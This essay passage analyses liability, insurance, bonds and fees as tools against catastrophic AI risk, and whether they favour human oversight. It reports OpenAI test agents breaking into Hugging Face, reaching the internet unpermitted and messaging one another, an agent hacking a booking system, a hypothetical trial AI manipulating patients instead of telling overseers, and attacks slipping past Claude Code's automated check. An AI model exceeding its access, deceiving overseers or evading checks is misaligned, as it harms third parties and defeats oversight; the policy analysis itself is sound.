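Even an insurer that can tell careful firms from careless ones has little reason to charge for damage beyond what it can pay. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1tn of harm, so the expected harm is $1bn a year. If its insurer can pay at most $20bn, the insurer expects to lose only $20m a year and bases the premium on that figure. A precaution that halved that chance would reduce the expected harm to other people by $500m a year but save the developer only about $10m a year in premiums.

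Insurance raises the level of harm at which a firm becomes judgment-proof, but does not remove the problem. An uninsured firm weighs the cost of care against the most it could lose, y. With accurately priced insurance, it weighs that cost against y + K, where K is the most its insurer can pay. If the possible harm is far larger than y + K, the firm still takes too little care.

Weil concedes that under his own plan for compulsory insurance, no private pool of capital could cover a disaster as large as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. But he argues that many precautions reduce both insured and uninsured losses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the causes included weakened safeguards and failed containment. Weil expects the gravest disasters to involve the same failures. A developer that improves containment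 to reduce its premium would then also reduce the risk that nobody insures. This is plausible for containment and security, but a precaution that helps only against the largest disasters would earn almost no discount.

Insurers can also overlook a danger completely. Trout notes that before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. He finds that they do better with catastrophes they already have in mind, such as nuclear accidents.

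### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must accept liability for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law limits how much they can owe.

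| Damage to the public from one accident | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $500m | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15.0bn | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0m per reactor |
| Next $0.75bn | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge of about $7.9m per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise |

The payments from the owners of all 95 reactors are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. The maximum premium rises with inflation every five years. The last adjustment, in October 2023, raised it by almost 25%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

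An owner pays no more than $24.7m per reactor in any year, so the full $165.9m would take almost seven years to collect. The limit makes the bill less likely to bankrupt the owners, but victims of a very large accident might have to wait for their money.

The first $500m of cover is cheap. A nuclear site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1m for it in 2025, or about 0.2% of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

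The largest American claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m, well within the insurance on the site. No American accident has exceeded that first layer of cover, so reactor owners have never had to pay retrospective premiums.

### A charge on rivals

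A retrospective premium resembles double liability because both charge a limited sum after a failure and nothing before it. But double liability charged the shareholders of the bank that had failed, whereas a retrospective premium also charges the owners of other reactors, including competitors of the company that had the accident. The premium should be easier to collect, because the owners of the 95 reactors are known companies that need a federal licence to operate, while a bank's receiver had to pursue scattered shareholders, many of them poorer by then.

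Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10bn of damage. The insurer pays the first $500m, and the owners then owe $100m for each of the 95 reactors. If the company responsible owns only that reactor, it pays about 1% of the damage, although it also loses the reactor. The other owners pay $9.4bn, so they have good reason to prevent such accidents.

However, no owner has much reason to act alone. If an inspection programme cost $5m a year and cut the annual chance of this accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would save the owners $9.5m a year in total but only $100,000 per reactor, so they would have to share the cost.

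In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The accident may have been a stronger motive than the prospect of retrospective premiums, because another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, regardless of who paid the claims.

### Whether nuclear insurers improved safety

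American Nuclear Insurers sells all the liability cover on American reactor sites. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premium after a bad inspection. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with the institute's own safety index, which is usually private, so the insurer can apparently recognise a badly run plant.

Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger of nuclear reactors well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study compared both figures with the accident record and found the insurers' more accurate.

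It is less clear that any of this made reactors safer. The average site paid about $1.5m for liability cover in 2025, so even a 50% surcharge would cost it only $750,000 a year. The insurers' maximum cover has hardly grown in real terms since 1957, which suggests they are still reluctant to risk much more of their own money. Weil says nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas, but also that the combination of regulation and liability almost entirely stifled its growth. Strict federal regulation was in force throughout this period, so the safety record alone cannot show how much the insurers, the institute or the government contributed to it.

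### The liability limit as a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its limit on liability a subsidy, because owners would not pay in full for the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90bn in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8bn for a similar disaster, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Supporters answer that victims can count on being paid, and sooner than they might be through ordinary lawsuits.

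Both sides have a point, since limited liability would protect many owners even without the Act. If a company with $5bn of assets and the usual $500m of insurance caused $90bn of damage with a single reactor, victims could collect at most $5.5bn without the Act. With it, they could collect $16.3bn, but the company would owe only $165.9m from its own funds instead of up to $5bn. Weil therefore thinks a limit of this kind makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes.

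The subsidy is more obvious for very small reactors. Those with a capacity below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums and need at most $74m of insurance. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560m.

### Making AI developers pay for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other leading developers should pay the rest. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims a bankrupt insurer leaves unpaid. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, using factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

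Suppose one of five developers has a 0.1% annual chance of causing $300bn of damage. It could pay $100bn, and the other four would owe $50bn each for the rest. A precaution that removed the danger would cost $150m a year but save the risky developer only $100m a year in expected losses, so it would not take the precaution out of self-interest. Its four rivals would save $50m each, or $200m together, so they would gain by jointly paying for the precaution or by insisting that the developer take it.

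Friedman hopes developers would respond by sharing safety research, agreeing on standards and outside audits, and forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done. Competitors that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what cooperation they allow. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

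The developers would also have to see what their rivals were doing. An electricity company reveals little of value when it lets another company's engineers inspect its control room, but AI developers will want to keep rivals out because their training methods are much of what they compete on. Outside auditors could instead inspect each laboratory and report only on its safety. Weil distrusts auditors whom a developer chooses and pays, but these auditors could answer to the rivals who would share the loss, and so would have a reason to be strict.

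Friedman's formula alone would give a developer little reason to add people to watch its systems. Using less computing power or earning less from AI would reduce the developer's share, but adding those people would not, unless the formula measured that too. A lower share would also reduce only what the developer pays for its rivals' disasters, not what it owes for its own.

Shared liability creates moral hazard if a developer expects others to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main remedy is to charge rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He would consider exceptions, for example if the bankrupt developer was close to a major safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company might buy its remains. In such cases the rivals' payments could be loans to the developer. He adds that developers who worried about reckless rivals would watch them more closely. This is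 true only if they can see enough to act on.

The arrangement might also entrench the largest developers. They would have a financial reason to keep weak newcomers out, since they would pay for a newcomer's disaster. If they also set the safety standards under an antitrust exemption, they could choose ones that only large companies could afford. A formula based on size would limit a small developer's share of its rivals' losses, but its rivals could still treat it as a danger.

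Friedman (2025) says in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the scheme would sit on top of any commercial insurance, which would only raise the point at which rivals began to pay. Damage beyond the wealth of the whole industry would remain uncovered. That wealth might shrink just when victims needed it, because a major AI disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company. Rivals would also owe nothing if courts did not hold the responsible developer liable.

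### A government fee for each training run

Governments often end up paying for disasters because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers pay for that protection in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. If experts estimated that a run had a 0.01% chance of causing a $1tn disaster, the fee would be $100m.

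The developer would lose this money whether or not a disaster followed, and taxpayers would cover any claims that exceeded the fees collected. The fee has to reflect the risk, or the programme will create the moral hazard Trout sees in funds such as the one for American oil spills, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. He makes a similar criticism of the fees that nuclear plants paid for government protection. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so the only way to reduce the fee was to design a smaller plant.

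To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 10% will call a danger "high" and 20% do, those 20% earn a reward. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so they expect others to underestimate how common it is. In theory, answering honestly therefore pays best as long as most others do the same.

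Developers would still want to understate the danger to keep their fees low. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger from competitors. He would therefore include far more independent experts than developers. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if everyone answered honestly, they might all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

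Trout's recommendation to base the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, raises another problem. If nothing else affected the fee, it would have the same fault he finds in the nuclear fees. He also considers setting a separate fee for each developer, which could reward precautions if the experts knew enough about them.

Some of the money would go back to the industry to pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more when several of them supported the same project. Under the formula that Trout recommends, a project receives

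(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. A project with one contribution of $4m gets $4m. A project with four contributions of $1m gets $16m, of which the government pays $12m. This rewards research that helps the whole industry and that no single developer would pay for.

The government's capacity to compensate victims is large but limited. Weil points to the American terrorism insurance programme, which caps total payouts at $100bn a year, though Congress could set a higher cap for AI. Trout notes that governments, too, would be unable to cover the damages from a disaster that threatens humanity's survival. The fee could still discourage developers from risking such a disaster, because they would pay it beforehand.

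### Catastrophe bonds

Private investors could put up money in advance instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would place money in a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would pay claims, and the investors would lose it. Claimants would not have to rely on an insurer's ability to pay, because the money would already be set aside.

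Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five large developers each paid about $10m a year, the resulting $50m would support $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could raise the cover to between $3bn and $5bn within a few years.

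The initial amount is no larger than what Trout thinks a few big insurers might offer. It would leave uncovered at least half of the harm that the deployer in the earlier examples could cause, and almost all of a $1tn disaster. Investors might eventually supply much more, since capital markets have far more money than insurers, but AI bonds would suit them less well than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on share prices, whereas an AI disaster would probably lower the value of investors' technology shares at the same time as they lost money on the bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

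The contract must define the disaster precisely. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court award of damages, which is accurate but could take years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. This would be quick, but such an event might not cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might happen without it.
- Total losses from AI across the industry passing a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would bear less of the consequences of its own failures.

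They also suggest a combination, in which the money would be set aside after a measurable event and a court would later decide whether to release it.

Since investors rather than the developer lose the money, the bond improves safety only if the developer's yearly payment depends on how careful it is. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which independent experts would calculate from safety tests and audits. But the payments would be small at first. Even if a bad score doubled a developer's payment from $10m to $20m, the extra $10m would be minor for companies that, by Reti and Weil's account, already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

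They argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger would seem to be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might instead have stayed away because they did not trust the bonds' trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore have courts make developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

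Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling the people in charge, it manipulates patients into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The patients could sue for their injuries, and the court would add damages for that larger danger.

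According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause. If a catastrophe costs H and there are N near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should pay H/N for each near miss.

A developer with a 0.1% annual chance of causing $1tn of harm has an expected harm of $1bn a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, it has about one a year and pays $1bn each time, which matches its expected harm. If there are only ten, it has about one every hundred years, and the damages for each should be $100bn. But if the developer and its insurer can pay only $20bn, its expected payment falls to $200m a year, a fifth of the expected harm. If the danger gives no warning, the developer would pay nothing. Weil uses the same contrast between 1,000 near misses and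 ten to show where his proposal stops working.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A company could train its system to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes that punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller harm is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, so a developer would pay most for the kinds of harm whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

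That would be hard for a court to estimate. Trout expects judges and juries to produce erratic figures, and thinks developers might find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety. He also says that damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The fee he proposes would avoid these lawsuits, but it would need similar estimates from experts.

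An economic model by Chen gives some support for making companies pay more than the actual harm. In it, higher liability for ordinary losses can stop companies from giving AI products too much autonomy, and can leave society better off even if it discourages some research. But when research can target extreme risks specifically, liability cannot produce the best result in the model, and regulating those risks may do better.

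### Disasters that end the courts

Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a much smaller disaster might still leave no working legal system. No one could then collect from the surviving developers or release the investors' money. The prospect of such payments would not deter the owners either, since they would expect to lose everything in that disaster with or without a law.

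Only money paid before the disaster could affect owners' decisions. Trout's fee and Weil's punitive damages would both be paid beforehand. So would the yearly payment on a catastrophe bond, but investors would have no reason to demand a higher payment for the risk of extinction, because extinction would make their money worthless to them whether or not they had bought the bond.

Weil thinks that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve advanced AI systems in advance, much as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the most advanced AI urgently needs government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate its dangers and reduce them before anyone is harmed. He does not make this conditional on how common near misses are.

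## Whether these measures would favour firms that keep human oversight

The case for all of these charges is that firms without reviewers would pay more than firms with them. They would then either rehire their reviewers or lose ground to firms that had kept theirs. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The charge falls on whoever decides how much oversight there is.
2. Insurers or sureties can tell good oversight from bad, and price the difference.
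3. Oversight reduces the losses that they cover.
4. The charge is larger than what a firm gains by automating before its rivals do.
5. Firms cannot avoid the charge by moving abroad or into an activity that the law does not cover.

Double liability and cash bonds can work even if no outsider can judge a firm's oversight, provided the owners know how their own firm works.

### Who decides about oversight

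Weil, Trout, Friedman and the ARCH model bill would all charge AI developers, although deployers usually decide how many people watch the system. A developer could pass the charge on to the customers that have no reviewers only if it knew which customers those were.

The user who gives a system its task may share responsibility, as Axios notes. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took someone else's place. No employer had any say in how closely he watched the agent. If a business builds its agent on a model that anyone can download, the model's developer may not know that the business exists.

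Sometimes the developer decides how much human oversight there is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask for permission before many of these commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions for individual and team subscribers have run in "auto mode" since 14 August unless the customer had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A charge on Anthropic would bear on this decision, which affects far more people than one hospital's staffing does.

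Customers can change the default, though, and many employees already had. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about a common type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Charging the employer would change this only if the employer noticed and objected.

A charge on developers would influence default settings more than staffing. To influence staffing, the law would also have to charge deployers, as Germany's rules for self-driving vehicles do.

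### What insurers can observe

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a useful test of whether insurers can price oversight, because it ties insurance for AI agents to its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that the company wants to give businesses a financial reason to reduce the risks of using agents.

The standard seems to require little human approval. According to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, which reproduces one of the standard's controls, flagging risky outputs for human review is optional. A firm that adopts this control has to define which outputs are risky and set up software to detect them, but a procedure for people to review those outputs is only "supplemental", though AIUC may have changed this since. The evidence for such a procedure can be a document that names the reviewers and sets targets for how fast they respond, which a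 reviewer who approves everything would easily meet.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's safety requirements. If an insurer gave the full discount on that basis, the deployer in the earlier example could keep a tenth of its reviewers for $300,000 a year and send the insurer their names and procedures. It would save $2.7m a year in wages and still avoid the $9m premium increase. Even if the remaining reviewers caught nothing, its owners would be about $1.7m a year better off, after allowing for the extra risk to their own $100m.

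AIUC also has a possible conflict of interest, because it writes the standard and profits from insuring the agents that pass. Zeltser compares this conflict with that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would itself bear losses on the agents it certifies. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by the AI security testing company Mindgard, says that AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. The partner would therefore pay the claims, though a run of bad claims might reduce AIUC's income because part of its commission is contingent.

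Insurers could get better evidence of human oversight from approval records and payroll. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises Amazon's cloud customers to record who approved each decision and when. Weil notes that workers' compensation insurers already compare their customers' estimated payroll with the actual figure at the end of each year. An insurer covering AI could check reviewers' wages in the same way. This would expose a firm that had dismissed its reviewers, but not one whose reviewers had stopped paying attention.

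An annual check may also come too late. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that an agent's behaviour can change with its tools and the other systems it deals with. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself recommended a documented safety assessment of each important deployment. That would be a good way to assess human oversight, because two hospitals can supervise the same software very differently.

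Weil expects insurers to charge more for any risk they cannot assess, so a firm with good reviewers could lower its premium by opening its records to the insurer. Firms that still refused would then look riskier to insurers. This works only if the insurer can recognise good reviewing, for example by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

### How well people catch errors

In the earlier example, reviewers cost $3m a year and reduce the annual chance of a $1bn failure from 1.1% to 0.1%, which prevents about 91% of failures. Expected harm without them is $11m a year, so they would still be worth their wages to society if they prevented only 27% of failures. Below that, the firm would be right to drop them, and an accurate premium would give it a financial reason to.

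In an experiment for Anthropic, a research company recruited 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though the command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

The testers became less careful as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They stopped six commands that the automated check, auto mode, would have allowed, so using both together would have raised the success rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

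Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and they might have been more careful with their own company's database. However, real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, but Anthropic thinks such a high rate means many users approve them by reflex.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. An AI model graded the harm.

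Neither comparison measures human oversight in the full sense. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but 3% of its requests to run a single command. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference is evidence that they pay attention, but not necessarily that they judge accurately.

The Amazon guidance likewise warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals", and advises firms to stop the agent only where human judgment could change the outcome. An employee who approves 400 requests an hour has nine seconds for each, but would have 15 minutes for each if software passed on only the riskiest 1%.

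Accurate premiums would push firms in this direction, but with far fewer reviewers. Suppose an automated check prevented 89% of the deployer's failures. The annual chance of a failure would fall from 1.1% to about 0.12%, and the expected harm to $1.2m. Even perfect reviewers could then save at most $1.2m a year, so a team that cost $3m would no longer be worthwhile. A smaller team that cost $500,000 might be. (A check that recognises dangerous commands may do much worse at preventing a disaster, so the real figure could be higher.)

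The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. An insurer with thousands of customers should worry about these missed commands, because every customer relying on the same check shares its blind spots. Human reviewers at different firms, even careless ones, are less likely to miss the same thing at the same time. An attacker can also search for the blind spots. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it, the check missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Human reviewers are probably most valuable to an insurer where a single fault in the software could produce claims from many customers at once.

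### Driving

Insurance claims from driving favour replacing the person. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. The data on human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Human Progress quotes the resulting figures:

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
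| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The estimate rests on only two injury claims, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Both claims were still open, and the cars had not driven far enough to provide much evidence about deaths. But the gap is large, and Waymo reports that its cars also did better than recent models with advanced driver assistance.

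The study compares driverless cars with human drivers, and its results imply that an insurer that priced these risks accurately would charge much less for the car without a driver. It does not show whether Waymo's cars would be even safer with people supervising them remotely, or what would happen if a German operator dismissed its technical supervisors.

At least one insurer already offers a discount for automated driving. Bloomberg Government's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that the American insurer Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) is engaged. The offer began in Arizona in January 2026. Lemonade receives data directly from the car and charges the usual rate for miles the customer drives manually. According to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026), customers with these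 policies pay a base rate plus, typically, a few cents per mile. At four cents a mile, 1,000 miles would add $40 to the bill if the customer drove and about $20 if FSD did.

Ubergizmo (2026) notes that FSD counts only as Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must keep watching the road. Lemonade's discount for using FSD therefore rewards customers for supervising the car instead of driving it. Lemonade attributes the discount to a lower accident rate, though an insurer may also cut prices to attract customers. The discount depends on whether FSD is engaged, which a car can report more easily than whether its driver is paying attention. Drivers may watch less closely as the system improves, much as Claude Code users stopped reading the prompts it showed them. If accidents still became rarer, the insurer would have no reason to withdraw the discount.

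This is good for anyone who wants fewer injuries. It also means that accurate pricing favours human oversight only where oversight reduces claims, and in some industries an unsupervised system will reduce them more.

### Ten years of growth and failure

Where reviewers do reduce losses, the charge still has to outweigh what a firm gains by doing without them. Suppose there are many firms like the deployer in the earlier example. Those without reviewers reinvest the $3m they save each year, which is 3% of a $100m firm, so they grow 3% a year faster. But 1.1% of them fail and disappear each year, compared with 0.1% of the careful firms. If g is the difference in annual growth, then over ten years the total size of the firms without reviewers, relative to the careful ones, changes by a factor of

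[(1 + g) × 0.989 / 0.999]¹⁰.

When g is 3%, the factor is 1.22, so the firms without reviewers grow as a group relative to the careful firms, even though more of them fail. About 895 of every 1,000 firms without reviewers survive the ten years, compared with 990 of every 1,000 careful firms, but the survivors without reviewers are 34% larger. Managers who copy successful competitors will copy these survivors, because the failed firms are no longer there to see.

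The next table adds some of the charges discussed earlier. It assumes that savings and charges grow in step with the firm.

| Measure | Extra yearly charge without reviewers | Difference in growth (g) | Relative size after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | +3% | 1.22 |
| Double liability on paid-in capital, which investors ignore | $0 | +3% | 1.22 |
| Double liability on paid-in capital, which investors price in | $0.4m | +2.6% | 1.17 |
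| $50m of risk-rated insurance | $0.5m | +2.5% | 1.16 |
| $200m surety bond, price reflects reviewers | $2m | +1% | 1.00 |
| $900m of risk-rated insurance | $9m | −6% | 0.49 |

Double liability does little here because it charges owners only after their firm fails. Careless firms that have been lucky so far pay nothing and keep growing. The rule slows them only if investors expect to be charged and so pay less for the shares, which leaves the firms with less money raised. Even then, an extra 1% annual chance of owing $40m adds an expected cost of only $0.4m a year.

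Unlimited pro rata liability would have the same effect as $900m of insurance if investors fully expected to pay, and no effect on growth if they ignored the liability. Californian share prices did not noticeably change when shareholders' unlimited liability ended, so relying on investors to price it in would be risky.

Firms without reviewers must pay a $9m premium even when nothing fails, so they shrink to about half their former size relative to firms that keep reviewers. Most owners would rehire their reviewers long before that, so in practice much of the effect would come from deterrence. But selection would still remove managers who never compared the premium with the cost of reviewers.

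These figures include only the savings on reviewers' wages, but a firm may also work faster without reviewers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Those customers may already have been more productive, and more changes do not always make a better product. But even part of that gain, if it lasted, could be worth more than the wages.

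If working faster added seven percentage points to the careless firms' annual growth, they would grow as fast as the careful ones despite the $9m premium. If it added ten points, they would grow by a factor of 1.34 relative to the careful firms.

The table also assumes that a firm's growth depends on its profits. Trout describes AI start-ups that spend investors' money very quickly, and those investors may pay the premium. He adds that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer can do more to restrain such a company by refusing it compulsory cover than by charging it a higher premium.

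### Moving abroad or outside the rules

When Texas began to require bonds from all well operators, many wells passed to other firms, but the oil stayed in Texas. Software is easier to move. A company that processes insurance claims could run its system from a country that requires neither human reviewers nor insurance, and still sell the service to American insurers.

The law can prevent much of this by requiring insurance where the harm would occur. Drivers need insurance for the roads they use, wherever the manufacturer built the car. Similarly, a state could forbid its hospitals to use an automated service that is not insured against harm to patients. This is harder for an activity with no local customer. An agent run from abroad can break into a company's computers even if nobody in that company's country has bought or approved the agent.

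A firm can also avoid a charge by moving its activity into a different legal category. If driverless vehicles needed expensive cover and driver-assistance systems did not, a carmaker could keep a person at the wheel mainly to stay in the cheaper category. A rule meant to preserve human oversight would then leave the driver to take the blame for a system that seldom needed help, though the driver might be no more attentive than the programmers who approved dangerous commands.

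A rule based on deployment would also miss accidents during research. Weil would have the policy cover the developer instead of its individual models, because ordinary commercial liability insurance already covers a company's operations as a whole. An accident in July 2026 shows why this matters.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that it had never intended to release. The company had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. A law that applied only to products on sale might therefore not have covered the accident.

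Human oversight had partly worked. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. But the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July, and who could have stopped the tests, did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They had the affected system repaired, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. Better oversight would probably have prevented the break-in, but an outside insurer would have struggled to price a danger that OpenAI's own leaders did not understand.

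Most of the immediate damage fell on Hugging Face. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected and its products kept working. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. According to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not plan to sue.

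A public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI says the case has no merit. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the Hugging Face hack.

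In its account of 26 August, a month before the lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had delayed its most advanced training runs, locked away the research model and tightened its security. No court, insurer or surety had ordered this. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards to the incident, which it calls a "warning shot", and to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. It may also have feared new regulation, lost customers or future lawsuits, and its own account cannot show how much each of these mattered.

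Double liability would have added nothing, because OpenAI did not fail. Insurance might have had only a modest effect. Hugging Face asked for $100m, less than the $300m of cover OpenAI had reportedly obtained for emerging AI risks. If that policy applied, the insurer could have paid and then raised the premium at the next renewal. A bond would have cost OpenAI money sooner if losing control of a system were enough to forfeit it, however little damage followed.

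OpenAI slowed down without facing a large bill, which is encouraging, but it is famous, and governments and newspapers were watching. A lender whose system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants may attract no attention, so it has less reason to stop unless it has to pay for the harm.

### Harms that nobody can claim for

Even a strict liability law might not make that lender pay, because applicants may never learn that the system made a mistake. If they do not sue, the lender's insurer has no losses to price, so it would give the lender no discount for having reviewers who correct such mistakes.

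Some harms may have no identifiable victim. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them one task at a time, without any sudden disaster. In their view, these institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These effects could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to weaken laws that protect workers.

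Accurately priced insurance could encourage firms to remove human oversight. Suppose a thousand hospitals dismiss their human reviewers because an automated system makes fewer mistakes. Patients are safer, claims fall, and insurers correctly lower premiums. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, many such decisions together could still leave people with less influence over how hospitals work, and no patient could sue for that loss.

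This prediction about whole societies may be wrong. Voters could keep control of a government that no longer needed their labour, just as retired people still vote and influence policy. But if the danger is real, higher liability limits would not help, because there would be no claim to pay. A government that wanted people to keep making certain decisions would have to require it directly, even where insurance records showed lower losses when machines made them.
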